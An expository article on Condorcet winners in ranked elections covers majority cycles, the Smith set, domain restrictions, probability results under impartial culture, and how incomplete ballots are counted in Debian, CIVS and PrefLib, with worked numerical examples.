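# Condorcet winners in incomplete ranked ballots: when they exist, and how candidate subsets are chosen to guarantee one

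## What a Condorcet winner is and how ballots become pairwise majorities

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority comparison, meaning that more voters rank the winner above each rival than below. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who argued in 1785 that elections should be decided by such comparisons. Some elections have no Condorcet winner, and when voters rank only some of the candidates, it can be hard to tell whether an election has one. One response is to work with a subset of the candidates, but different ways of choosing the subset achieve different things.

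On a ranked ballot, a voter lists candidates from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a complete ranking as one that orders any two candidates and never puts a candidate above itself. It is also transitive, so a voter who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Such ballots allow a head-to-head contest between A and B without a second election. One counts the ballots with A above B and those with B above A, ignoring the other candidates. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to count, or 6 for four candidates and 45 for ten.

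### A small election, pair by pair

The encyclopedia's opening example has 21 voters and four candidates.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B > C > D |
| 5 | A > C > B > D |
| 7 | B > D > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > D > A |

The pairwise count table turns these ballots into head-to-head results. Each cell holds the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | A | B | C | D |
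|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **B** | 13 | – | 10 | 21 |
| **C** | 13 | 11 | – | 14 |
| **D** | 13 | 0 | 7 | – |

The entry for C over B, for instance, adds the 5 voters in the second group to the 6 in the fourth. C beats A 13–8, B 11–10 and D 14–7, so C is the Condorcet winner, although only 6 voters put C first, compared with 8 for A and 7 for B. A would win under plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, even though A loses all three of its head-to-head contests.

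The majority graph is a diagram of the same results, with an arrow from each candidate to every candidate they beat. Here C has arrows to A, B and D, B has arrows to A and D, and D has one to A. The graph omits the margins, so C's one-vote win over B looks the same as B's 21–0 win over D. If equal numbers of voters prefer each of two candidates to the other, the pair is tied and has no arrow. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) points out that ties can't occur with an odd number of voters if every voter ranks every candidate. A majority graph without ties is called a tournament.

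When no candidate beats every other, the usual fallback is the Smith set. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, define it using what they call dominating sets, which are non-empty groups of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. The full list always qualifies, since nobody is outside it. Dominating sets nest inside one another. In the 21-voter election they are {C}, {B, C}, {B, C, D} and the full list. The Smith set is the smallest dominating set, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it contains only that candidate. In a tournament it can never have exactly two members, because one of them would beat the other and so be a Condorcet winner.

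### The three-voter cycle

The smallest standard example of an election with no Condorcet winner has three voters. The first ranks A > B > C, the second B > C > A and the third C > A > B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. Such a loop in the majority graph is called a majority cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but a different pair of voters forms each majority. The first and third voters put A over B, the first and second put B over C, and the second and third put C over A. No voter belongs to all three majorities, so the majority results need not form a consistent ranking.

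The Smith set of this election contains all three candidates, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. A more troubling problem is that a Smith set can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank B > D > C > A, A > B > D > C and C > A > B > D. All three prefer B to D, but A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so the Smith set contains all four candidates. A chair who wanted D could get D elected by calling a vote on A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D.

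Condorcet knew that majority preferences could form a cycle. In his first example, translated in Barnett's *The French Connection*, 60 voters prefer A to B by 33–27, B to C by 42–18 and C to A by 35–25. He thought his method could still handle such cases, and proposed setting aside the result with the least support. Here that is A over B, which leaves B on top, although scholars have found his general procedure vague. According to Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), the paradox then fell into obscurity for nearly 150 years, until the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow revived it. Black's 1948 paper, summarised in Vlek's *Duncan Black*, took a committee's decision to be the motion, if any, that gets a simple majority over every other. Black also showed that such a motion exists when preferences are single-peaked, meaning roughly that each voter likes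 options less the further they lie from a favourite point on a line. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) opened the way to a much broader impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible collection of rankings into one social ranking while respecting unanimity, avoiding a dictator and ordering each pair solely by how voters order that pair. Igersheim's *Duncan Black and group decision-making* quotes a description of the two men's quarrel over priority as "bitter and unresolved".

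### Whether the Condorcet winner should win

Many theorists hold that a voting method should elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, a requirement known as the Condorcet criterion. The case for it starts from two-candidate elections. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for such elections that treats voters alike, treats the candidates alike, follows unanimous opinion and lets any added support break a tie. A Condorcet winner is the candidate whom majority rule would pick over each rival in a one-on-one contest.

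Foley and Maskin (2025) argue for the Condorcet criterion in their primer *Condorcet Voting*, using an election between Blue, Purple and Red, ordered politically from left to right. In it, 45% of voters rank Red > Purple > Blue, 25% rank Purple > Red > Blue and 30% rank Blue > Purple > Red. Plurality rule elects Red. So does ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots. Purple is eliminated first, and Red then beats Blue. But Purple would beat Red 55–45 and Blue 70–30 head to head, so both methods elect Red even though a majority prefers Purple. Now suppose Blue's supporters moved Blue to the bottom of their ballots. Purple would have 55% of first choices and would clearly deserve to win, although nobody had changed their mind about Purple and Red. Foley and Maskin argue that voters' opinions of Blue, who was never going to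 win, should not decide between the other two.

The best-known objection to always electing the Condorcet winner comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most persuasive. Saari takes an 81-voter example from Condorcet himself and splits it into three blocks.

| Ranking | All voters | Cyclic block | Reversed cyclic block | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
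| A > B > C | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 29 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| B > C > A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C > B > A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **A over B – B over A** | **41–40** | **20–10** | **1–2** | **20–28** |

A beats B by a single vote and C by 60–21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the first block is the three-voter cycle multiplied by ten, and the second is a cycle running the other way. Each candidate comes first, second and third equally often within each block, so Saari argues that the opinions inside it cancel out and the other 48 voters should decide. They prefer B to A, 28–20, and A beats B overall only because of the votes in the first block.

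A defender of Condorcet can answer that the block does favour A over B, by 20 to 10, and looks balanced only if C counts too. This is the same argument as the one about Blue, since C has no chance in this election. The two sides disagree about whether a voter's placing of C is evidence about A and B. In the cyclic block, the 20 voters who prefer A to B rank A directly above B, while the 10 who prefer B to A rank C in between. If a gap of two places signals a preference twice as strong, the block is balanced. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below, makes that assumption, and it elects B by 109 points to 101. Pairwise counting doesn't, and Foley and Maskin concede that their preferred method therefore ignores intensity. It is impossible to tell from rankings alone who is right, since a voter may put C between two candidates for many reasons.

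Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no method meeting the Condorcet criterion can always leave its result unchanged when a cyclic block joins the electorate. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, any method that meets the criterion will sometimes give voters a better result if they stay home.

### Ballots that leave something out

So far every voter has ranked every candidate, but real voters often don't. A partial ballot leaves the order of some candidates unstated. Mathematically, it is a partial order, which is transitive but need not compare every pair. Foley and Maskin propose a ballot that could easily produce such gaps. It would ask voters about each pair separately, for example Ryan against Portman, Ryan against Vance and Portman against Vance. If a voter marked Ryan over Vance and skipped the other two questions, Portman could be first, second or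 last in that voter's full ranking.

The most common kind of partial ballot is the truncated ballot, which ranks only a voter's top few candidates. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, 11% of voters ranked only Sarah Palin. Those ballots place Palin above Nick Begich and Mary Peltola but don't rank Begich and Peltola against each other. Foley and Maskin read them as expressing no preference between the two, though some of these voters may well have had one.

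Gaps like these can determine whether a Condorcet winner exists. In the 21-voter election, C beats B only 11–10. Suppose one of the five voters with A > C > B > D stops after A, and the count uses only the preferences stated on ballots. B and C now tie 10–10, despite the odd number of voters. Both still beat A and D, so there is no Condorcet winner and the Smith set is {B, C}. If a second voter in that group stops after A, B beats C 10–9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, although no voter's preferences have changed. Fewer than half of the 21 voters rank B above C, but a Condorcet winner only needs more voters to rank it above each rival than below. Other ways of counting unranked candidates would give different results.

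### Shortening the list and choosing a set

When an election has no Condorcet winner, one can remove candidates until someone beats all who remain. Another option is to choose a Condorcet winning set, which is a set of candidates such that, for each candidate outside it, fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to every member of the set.

Removing C from the three-voter cycle leaves the ballots A > B, B > A and A > B, so A wins 2–1. However, C would still beat A if readmitted. Removing A instead would make B the winner, and removing B would make C the winner, so whoever chooses which candidate to remove also chooses the winner.

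We can now compare C with A and B as a set. The first voter prefers both to C, the second prefers only B to C, and the third prefers C to both. Only one voter in three prefers C to both, so C has no majority against the set. C would have a majority against A alone, because the second and third voters prefer C to A. Including B prevents this because the second voter prefers B to C.

The two procedures are easy to confuse because both ended with A and B. Shortening the list shows that A beats B, but it ignores C. Choosing the set shows that C cannot win a majority against the pair, but it does not settle which of the two should fill a single office. Other subsets meet one aim but not the other. A is trivially the winner of a one-candidate list, but A alone is not a Condorcet winning set. The full list of three is trivially a Condorcet winning set because it leaves no one out, but it has no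 Condorcet winner. The Smith set is more demanding than a Condorcet winning set because each of its members must beat every outsider on its own. The pair A and B does not meet this condition because C beats A.

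## When complete rankings produce a Condorcet winner

An election needs a shortened list or a winning set only if the full list of candidates has no Condorcet winner. When rankings are complete, a Condorcet winner is certain to exist if the voters' preferences share enough structure, and otherwise its existence depends on chance.

### Candidates on a line

Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged on one line so that, on each side of their favourite, every voter prefers closer candidates to more distant ones. The line does not determine how a voter compares two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the position of their favourites. By Black's theorem, this voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd.

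Take four candidates, A, B, C and D, from left to right, and five voters.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C > D |
| 2 | B > A > C > D |
| 3 | C > B > D > A |
| 4 | D > C > B > A |
| 5 | D > C > B > A |

Voter 3 is the median voter and ranks C first, so C should win. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer C to both A and B, and voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer C to D. C therefore beats each of the other candidates 3–2, although D has more first choices than C. Voters need not agree much for a Condorcet winner to exist, since voters 1 and 5 have opposite rankings here.

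The same argument works in general. Let M be the median voter's favourite, and X any candidate to the left of M. The median voter and every voter to the right have favourites at M or to the right of it. Moving left from their favourite, each of these voters reaches M before X, so each prefers M to X. They make up at least (n + 1)/2 of the n voters, a majority. The same reasoning with left and right swapped covers candidates to the right of M.

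When the number of voters is even, there may be no Condorcet winner. Without voter 5, for example, the two middle voters favour B and C, who tie 2–2.

### Sen's value restriction

If preferences are single-peaked, no voter ranks the middle one of any three candidates last among the three. In the three-voter cycle, each candidate is last for somebody, so those ballots are not single-peaked. In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen gave a more general condition, value restriction, that also prevents cycles. For complete rankings, it requires every set of three candidates to include one whom no voter ranks first among the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. Akello-Egwel, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2025) call these requirements "never conditions" in *Condorcet domains on at most seven alternatives*.

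With an odd number of voters, value restriction rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In such a cycle, more than half the voters prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, so at least one voter belongs to both majorities and ranks A > B > C. By the same reasoning, another voter ranks B > C > A and a third ranks C > A > B. Across these three voters, each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. This violates value restriction, which requires at least one of the three candidates to be never first, never second or never last.

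A majority graph with no ties and no three-candidate cycles has no longer cycles either. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-candidate cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way. Some candidate must therefore be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each candidate to another who beats them and eventually return to a candidate already visited, which would form a cycle. With no ties, an unbeaten candidate beats every other candidate and is the Condorcet winner.

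The 21-voter election, with the four rankings A > B > C > D, A > C > B > D, B > D > C > A and C > B > D > A, is value-restricted but not single-peaked. Each of A, B and C comes last among those three on some ballot, which single-peaked preferences rule out. But every voter ranks A either above all the others or below them all, so A is never in the middle of any three candidates. Nobody ranks B last among the remaining three, B, C and D. Any odd number of voters using only these four rankings would therefore produce a Condorcet winner, however many chose each one.

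### Condorcet domains

A set of rankings is a Condorcet domain if, whenever an odd number of voters each pick a ranking from the set, the majority results form a consistent ranking of the candidates. Akello-Egwel and colleagues give two equivalent tests for this. The first is value restriction. The second, which Ward proved in 1965, is that the set contains no copy of the three-voter cycle on any three candidates.

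Condorcet domains are small. For example, there are only 2ⁿ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings of n candidates on a fixed line. A voter's last choice must be at one end of the line, the second-to-last at one end of what remains, and so on, with two options at each step until one candidate is left. Peter Fishburn found a construction that gives larger domains for four or more candidates, and the largest possible domains for up to seven.

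| Candidates | All rankings | Single-peaked rankings on one line | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 |

With seven candidates, the guarantee therefore requires excluding at least 98% of the possible rankings. Raz proved in 2000 that the largest domain grows no faster than cⁿ, where n is the number of candidates and c is a constant. The number of possible rankings, n!, grows much faster, so the share that a domain can include shrinks towards zero.

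This condition is hard to meet in a large electorate because a single unusual ballot can violate it, although deleting some candidates may restore it. Meeting it guarantees a Condorcet winner, but elections that don't meet it often have one too. In Saari's 81-voter example, the voters used all six rankings of three candidates, including both cycles, and A was still the Condorcet winner.

### More than one dimension

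Black's theorem depends on policies lying along a single line. Suppose instead that policies are points on a map, with tax rates rising from west to east and defence spending from south to north. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it, and anyone may propose any point. Barbaro and Kurella note that guaranteeing a Condorcet winner then requires the radial symmetry that Plott described in 1967. In the simplest case, the winning policy is one voter's ideal point, and the other voters can be paired so that the ideal points in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

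An example with five voters shows how fragile this is. Suppose one voter's ideal policy is at the centre of the map and the others' are one unit to the north, south, east and west. The centre beats every other policy, because moving in any direction brings the policy closer to at most two voters. But if the northern voter's ideal shifts slightly east, the centre can be beaten. A short step mostly east and very slightly south brings the policy closer to the northern, southern and eastern voters, who outvote the other two.

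Every other policy can also be beaten. A point north or south of the east–west line through the centre loses to a point slightly nearer that line, and any point on the line other than the centre loses to one slightly nearer the centre. So a small change in one voter's preferences means that every policy on the map can be defeated. McKelvey showed in 1979 that, without Plott's symmetry, a cycle among three policies can extend across the whole set of options.

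When Plott's condition fails, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed, but a list of four or five candidates may well include one. This is because a policy that would defeat the centre affects the election only if a candidate stands for it.

### Three candidates and random rankings

When nothing guarantees a Condorcet winner, we can still ask how likely one is. The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with every possible ranking equally likely.

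With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles of ballots. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires one voter with each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, because any two majorities share a voter. The voters can divide these rankings among themselves in six ways, and the reverse cycle adds another six, so 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, or 5.6%. In *Counting Condorcet*, Embar and Zeilberger extend the count to larger electorates. With five voters, 540 of 7,776 profiles are cyclic, or 6.9%.

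As the number of voters grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches

3/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 91.2%.

Guilbaud published this value in 1952 without explaining how he got it. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari derive it in full in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, starting from the correlation between a candidate's two contests. In four of the six rankings, A is first or last, so the voter prefers A to both B and C or to neither. In the other two, A is in the middle, so the voter prefers A to only one of them. The correlation is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. With many voters, A's two margins follow a bivariate normal distribution with that correlation, and both are positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 30.4%. At most one candidate can be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that one of the three is the winner is three times that.

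If the two contests were independent, A would win both a quarter of the time, and the total would be 75%. The actual total is 16 points higher because a candidate who beats one rival is more likely to beat the other. With an even number of voters, ties make a winner less likely. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari show that the chance of a tie falls to zero as the electorate grows, so the limit is the same as for odd numbers.

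Another model, impartial anonymous culture, treats every tally of how many voters hold each ranking as equally likely. Three voters can produce 56 tallies, of which two (3.6%) are cyclic. Impartial culture gives a cyclic tally six times the weight of a unanimous one, because there are six ways to distribute three different rankings among three voters and only one way to give them all the same ranking. Impartial anonymous culture weights these tallies equally, which makes agreement more likely. Embar and Zeilberger prove that with 2n − 1 voters, the cyclic share is 2·C(n + 3, 5)/C(2n + 4, 5), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. As n grows, this share approaches 1/16, so the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches 93.75%.

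### Adding candidates

More candidates make a Condorcet winner less likely in both models. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, tabulates the probabilities for impartial culture. The probabilities for impartial anonymous culture are much harder to compute. The method is to treat the shares of voters holding each ranking as coordinates, so that "A beats B" becomes a linear inequality, and measure the fraction of the space of possible elections that satisfies the inequalities. With five candidates, the space has 119 dimensions. Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017), in *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections*, confirm an earlier probability of 1717/2048 for four candidates. Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, calculate the exact probability for five.

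| Candidates | Impartial culture, 3 voters | Impartial culture, very many voters | Impartial anonymous culture, very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| 6 | 79.8% | 68.5% | – |
| 7 | 76.1% | 63.1% | – |
| 8 | 72.9% | 58.5% | – |
| 10 | – | 51.1% | – |

In 1971 Robert May (not the Kenneth May who proved the 1952 theorem on majority rule) showed that under impartial culture this decline continues all the way to zero. For m candidates and very many voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is

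P(m) = (m/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) · (1 − Φ(u))^(m−1) du,

where the integral runs over all values of u, and Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u.

Any two of a candidate's contests have correlation 1/3, so each margin can be split into a part common to all the contests and a part specific to one rival. In the formula, u represents the common part, and lower values favor the candidate. Once u is fixed, the contests are independent and the candidate wins each with probability 1 − Φ(u), so the chance of beating all m − 1 rivals is (1 − Φ(u))^(m − 1). Adding a rival lowers a candidate's chance of beating all the others, and multiplying by m, the number of possible winners, does not make up for the drop, so a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as m grows.

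Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari put May's rate of decline at about 1/m. They also give a shorter proof that the limit is zero, which bounds P(m) by a constant divided by √(2m + 1). They prove that each added candidate lowers the probability.

The probability also falls to zero as the number of candidates grows if the number of voters stays fixed at three or more. For three voters and m candidates, May found that the probability is close to 2.78/√m when m is large, which is about 28% for 100 candidates and 3% for 10,000. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) extends the result to any fixed odd number of voters, 2k − 1. The probability then shrinks in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k), so it falls faster with five voters than with three. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that in random elections with a fixed list of candidates and many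 voters, a Condorcet winning set of two almost always exists.

### Why impartial culture is a benchmark

Few people would expect real voters to rank candidates at random, as impartial culture assumes. The assumption matters so much because it makes every pair of candidates tied on average, so random variation decides each contest, however many people vote.

Suppose instead that each voter independently has a 51% chance of ranking A above any given rival. A's expected lead over that rival is then 2% of the electorate, and the standard deviation of the lead is about the square root of the number of voters. With 100 voters, the expected lead is 2 and the standard deviation is 10, so A's advantage has little effect. With 10,000 voters, the figures are 200 and 100, and A beats a given rival about 98% of the time. With a million voters, they are 20,000 and 1,000, and A is practically certain to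 beat all nine rivals in a ten-candidate election. Under impartial culture, the chance that any candidate does so is only 51%.

The Mallows model builds in a shared tendency more systematically. It starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more swaps of neighbouring candidates it takes to reach them. If swaps carry no penalty, the model is impartial culture. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that with any penalty, the probability that the top candidate in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1 as the electorate grows. The probability that the bottom candidate wins falls to zero exponentially fast. Parties, reputations and shared information pull real voters in common directions and, unsurprisingly, Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in their survey data from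 253 elections.

But a shared tendency can also make a Condorcet winner less likely. Suppose each voter picks A > B > C, B > C > A or C > A > B with equal chance. Each voter then has a 2/3 chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and C to A. In a large electorate, the majority preferences will almost certainly form that cycle, leaving no Condorcet winner. Even with three voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner is 7/9, or 78%, compared with 94% under impartial culture.

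Sauermann shows that, for any number of candidates and any odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter's ranking is equally likely to be any of the cyclic rankings. William Gehrlein had argued that impartial culture gives the lowest probability. In the cyclic model, all voters who don't rank a given candidate first prefer the same rival to that candidate, so a candidate can be the Condorcet winner only if more than half of the voters rank them first.

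Impartial culture is still the worst case in one sense. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that with three candidates and a very large electorate, it gives the highest chance of a cycle among populations whose average preferences are not already cyclic. For more candidates, they only conjecture this. Their result also weakens a common kind of evidence for more realistic models. When one earlier simulation let voters rank candidates as equal, the chance of a cycle among a million voters fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that almost any change to the model would have lowered it, so the fall does not show that the new assumption is more realistic.

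The restriction to very large electorates is essential. Suppose slightly more than half the population ranks A > B > C, and the rest divide equally between C > A > B and B > C > A. A beats B and B beats C comfortably, but A is barely ahead of C. In a small electorate drawn from this population, C will beat A nearly half the time and complete a cycle. The narrower A's lead over C, the more voters it takes to make this unlikely.

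## How incomplete ballots are counted

The probabilities in the previous section are for elections in which every voter ranks every candidate. When voters leave candidates out, the counting rules must specify how to treat the omitted candidates.

Members of Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system and decides many questions by ranked vote, argued on a mailing list about how to count unmarked options. In *Re: Our counting procedure* (2001), one member suggested that a ballot marking a single option, written "--1--", had no effect because it compared no two options. Steve Greenland replied that the unmarked options could also count as tied for last, which would make the ballot the same as "22122".

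Like Greenland, Debian's constitution uses the bottom reading, which places every ranked option above every unranked one and treats the unranked options as tied. The online polling service CIVS also lets voters mark a choice "no opinion", which gives no information about how it compares with the others. This is the listed-pairs reading, in which a ballot counts in a head-to-head contest only if the voter ranked both candidates. A ballot that ranks one choice first and marks the rest "no opinion" therefore has no effect.

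Software for analysing elections often supports two ways of treating unranked candidates. In *Source code for pref_voting.rankings*, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) define a "strict" preference as one between two ranked candidates. An "extended strict" preference can also be for a ranked candidate over an unranked one. According to the package's documentation, *Profiles with Ties*, switching between the two may change the margins.

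### One set of ballots, different results

Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C. 45 list only A, 30 list B then A, and 25 list C then B.

| Contest | Bottom reading | Listed-pairs reading |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 55–45 | 30–0 |
| B against C | 30–25 | 0–25 |
| A against C | 75–25 | 0–0 |

Under the bottom reading, B beats both A and C, so B is the Condorcet winner. The 45 voters who listed only A count as preferring A to B and C, but as having no preference between B and C, so the other 55 voters decide that contest.

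Under the listed-pairs reading, C beats B, B beats A, and A and C tie because nobody ranked both. There is no Condorcet winner. C is the only unbeaten candidate, although 75 of the 100 voters left C off their ballots. A voter who prefers B to C must list C for that preference to count, and none of B's 30 supporters did, so only C's own supporters counted in the contest between B and C.

A stricter rule uses the counts from the bottom reading but requires a majority of all 100 voters to win a contest. B's 55 votes are enough against A, but its 30 votes against C are not. Again there is no Condorcet winner.

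### Relative and absolute majorities

Suppose W voters prefer X to Y, L voters prefer Y to X, and U voters state no preference between them. X has a relative majority over Y if W > L, and an absolute majority if W > L + U, meaning that more than half of all voters prefer X. An absolute majority rule therefore treats the U voters as if they preferred Y. If all voters rank all candidates, U is zero and the two rules agree.

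*Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) requires a candidate to have the support of more than half the voters to win a pairwise comparison when rankings are complete, but only more votes for than against when ballots are truncated. Debian and CIVS also use this relative majority. According to CIVS's description of its counting methods, the votes for and against a candidate in a pairwise comparison may add up to less than the number of ballots.

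The argument for requiring an absolute majority is that the result can't depend on preferences voters left out. A candidate with an absolute majority against every rival is a necessary Condorcet winner, one who would win however the ballots were completed. But the requirement can be very hard to meet. In the example, only 55 of the 100 voters compare B with C, so B would need the support of 51 of those 55, or 93%. If A's 45 supporters hadn't voted, B's 30 votes out of 55 would have been an absolute majority, even though those 45 voters expressed no view about B and C.

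Debian handles low participation separately. When a vote has a quorum, a minimum number of voters must rank each option above a default option, but an option doesn't need the support of half the electorate in every contest.

Incomplete ballots cause a related problem for methods that add up points, such as Total Vote Runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Election Law Blog explains that if a voter leaves out several candidates, the method must treat them as tied for the unfilled places, or it may fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Suppose 35 voters list only A, 35 list only C, 18 list B then A, and 18 list B then C. Under the bottom reading, B beats each rival 36–35. But if unranked candidates get no points, B has 72 points and A and C have 88 each, so B is eliminated first. If unranked candidates share the remaining point, B has 107 points and A and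 C have 105.5 each.

### How PrefLib stores incomplete ballots

PrefLib, the public library of preference data, has four formats for rankings, set out in PrefLib's *Format Specification*.

| Format | Must each ballot include every candidate? | Are ties allowed? | The 45 ballots for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC (strict orders, complete) | Yes | No | Not possible |
| SOI (strict orders, incomplete) | No | No | 45: 1 |
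| TOC (orders with ties, complete) | Yes | Yes | 45: 1,{2,3} |
| TOI (orders with ties, incomplete) | No | Yes | 45: 1 |

Each line of a file gives the number of voters who share a ranking, then the ranking itself. Here 1, 2 and 3 stand for A, B and C, and braces mark a tie. A file must use the most restrictive format that fits, so the example's original ballots would go in an SOI file.

The TOC line adds a claim that is not in the SOI line: that these voters rank B and C equally, below A. PrefLib labels files with such additions "imbued" and often publishes an imbued TOC file alongside the original SOI file, as it does for the Irish ballots. Anyone who counts the TOC file has adopted the bottom reading, perhaps without noticing.

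*A Testbed to Enable Comparisons Between Competing Approaches for Computational Social Choice* (Doucette and Cohen, 2016) reproduces SOI data from the 2002 election for Debian's leader. In that data, 60 voters ranked Bdale Garbee, Branden Robinson, Raphael Hertzog and "None Of The Above", in that order. Another 40 listed the three people in the same order and stopped. After conversion, PrefLib's TOC file merges these two groups into one line of 100 voters. For the nine voters who listed only Garbee, the file has a line that ties the other three options.

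Requiring an absolute majority would have made no difference in this election. The 11 most common rankings in the TOC file cover 420 of the 475 voters. Those voters alone give Garbee 266 votes against Robinson, 304 against Hertzog and 420 against "None Of The Above". Each total is more than half of 475, so Garbee was the Condorcet winner under the bottom reading regardless of how the other 55 voters ranked the candidates.

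PrefLib has also provided pairwise data. *PREFLIB* (Mattei and Walsh, 2013), which introduced the library, describes "induced" files that hold a majority graph or pairwise counts derived from rankings. The current specification has no separate format for pairwise counts, but it still gives a pairwise relation computed from complete rankings as an example of induced data. *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*, also by Mattei and Walsh, mentions a tool that turns strict orders into pairwise comparisons.

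Converting ballots to pairwise counts requires no assumptions when every ballot ranks all the candidates. If some ballots are truncated, the counts depend on how the software treats unranked candidates, and someone who receives only the counts can't recompute them under a different interpretation. One remedy is to state the interpretation in the ballot file. Electowiki's *Condorcet Election Format* describes a file format with an optional setting for this.

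### Why voters leave candidates out

The best way to read an incomplete ballot depends on why the voter stopped ranking. The voter may be indifferent among the remaining candidates, as Foley and Maskin assumed of the Alaskans who ranked only Sarah Palin. In that case, the bottom reading, which treats the unranked candidates as tied for last, describes the voter's preferences correctly. A relative majority is then a natural test, since a voter with no preference between two candidates has no reason to block either.

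Other voters leave out candidates they know nothing about. PrefLib includes surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which respondents scored only the parties they knew. Ranking an unfamiliar party below one that a respondent scored zero would record a preference the respondent never expressed, so the listed-pairs reading fits these data better. But in elections, this reading can let a little-known candidate with few supporters beat much better-known rivals, as C did against B with 25 supporters. CIVS advises voters that it is often better to give a low rank to a choice they dislike or know nothing about. "No opinion" is meant for voters who aren't supposed to judge a particular choice, but many use it to express dislike, and the listed-pairs reading discards that preference.

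Some ballots are incomplete because they limit how many candidates a voter can rank. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2022) reports limits of three in Oakland, four in Alaska and five in New York City. A sincere voter who fills every space prefers the listed candidates to the others, but may also have preferences among the others. Ayadi and colleagues therefore place listed candidates above unlisted ones and treat any two unlisted candidates as incomparable rather than tied. The pairwise counts are the same as if unlisted candidates were tied for last, because in both cases the ballot adds no vote for either one over the other. But under this interpretation, the counts are an estimate of the unknown result from full rankings rather than a description of what voters want.

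That estimate can be wrong. Ayadi and colleagues give an example with 62 voters.

| Voters | Full ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | A > D > C > B |
| 10 | B > C > D > A |
| 15 | C > D > B > A |
| 17 | D > C > A > B |

With complete ballots, D is the Condorcet winner, beating A 42–20, B 52–10 and C 37–25. If voters may list only one candidate, the bottom reading is the same as plurality rule and makes A the Condorcet winner, by 20–10 over B, 20–15 over C and 20–17 over D. With two spaces, D wins again and beats A 32–20. The listed-pairs reading does much worse with two spaces. A beats D 20–0, because none of the 42 voters who prefer D to A has room to list both.

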